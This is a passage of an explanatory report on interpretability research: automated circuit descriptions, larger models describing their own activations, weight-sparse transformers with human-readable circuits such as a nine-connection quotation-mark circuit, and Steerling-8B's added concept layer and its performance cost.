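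*ADAG* (2026) automates more of the process. It traces a circuit of MLP neurons, groups them by what influences them and what they influence, and writes a description of each group. Pipelines like this remove much of the labour, but researchers still need experiments. The 97 successes come from questions where the researchers knew which step to look for, and Heap and colleagues found that automatic labels can score about as well on random models as on trained ones. A language model's label for a feature is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing the feature.

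### Where larger models are clearer

Larger models may also be better at describing their own activations. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) tested this on Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained a small add-on for each model that let it describe an activation vector in words, then checked whether a search based on the description found the right topic.

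Larger models contain more knowledge, which could by itself explain why their descriptions are better. To test this, the researchers had each model describe the same topics from their names, without using the names in the description. These descriptions stopped improving at a medium model size, while the descriptions of activations kept improving, so the gain doesn't come only from greater knowledge of the topics. Size alone was not enough, however, because without the add-on's training, the right topic was among the top 100 results less than 2 per cent of the time at every size.

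Two other methods also give some evidence against the idea that information inside a model becomes harder to read as the model grows. In the Jacobian lens experiments, exchanging concepts worked more often in Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses activations to choose which multi-token words should become single tokens. Across Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, it shortened texts more in larger models, with one exception. These results do not show that the whole computation gets easier to follow.

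### Building readable models

Developers can train a model that is easier to explain, instead of trying to explain an ordinary one after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, but nearly all their weights are nonzero, so they are not sparse in this sense.

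Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that did well with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for one kind of mark and negative for the other. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

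Another circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far to track whether a list contains a nested list. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model choose the wrong closing brackets, and it did. This was a demanding test of the explanation because the researchers had not used the failure to find the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

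Making the weights sparser makes a model easier to read but worsens its predictions if the total number of parameters is held fixed. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between the two, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call the models extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Reading the circuits is also still slow. Each of the three they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day, although they had chosen tasks that looked simple.

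A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also have early results on training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. This might bring the benefits to models that people use, but researchers would have to show that the sparse model computes its answers the same way as the original, which is also the main difficulty with attribution graphs.

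Madsen and colleagues give up less performance because they make less of the model readable. Their model, Steerling-8B, is an ordinary, dense Transformer with a layer of concepts added just before the output. This layer accounts for 4 per cent of the model's parameters. To train the model, they built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts.

Steerling-8B's developers measured how the concept layer affects performance by training models with and without it on the same amounts of computing, over a thousandfold range. The layer made the models somewhat worse, but the difference stayed small and did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B itself came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. That gap reflects both the concept layer and less training, so the matched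 comparison is the better measure of the layer's effect.

Madsen and colleagues also report that their models became easier to interpret as they grew. Larger models predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and passed more of each prediction through the concept layer instead of around it. These are the developers' own measures, and they cover only the last step of the computation. Madsen and colleagues calculate that the concept layer would take up less than 1 per cent of a frontier model's parameters, but this is untested at that scale, as Steerling-8B has only 8 billion parameters.
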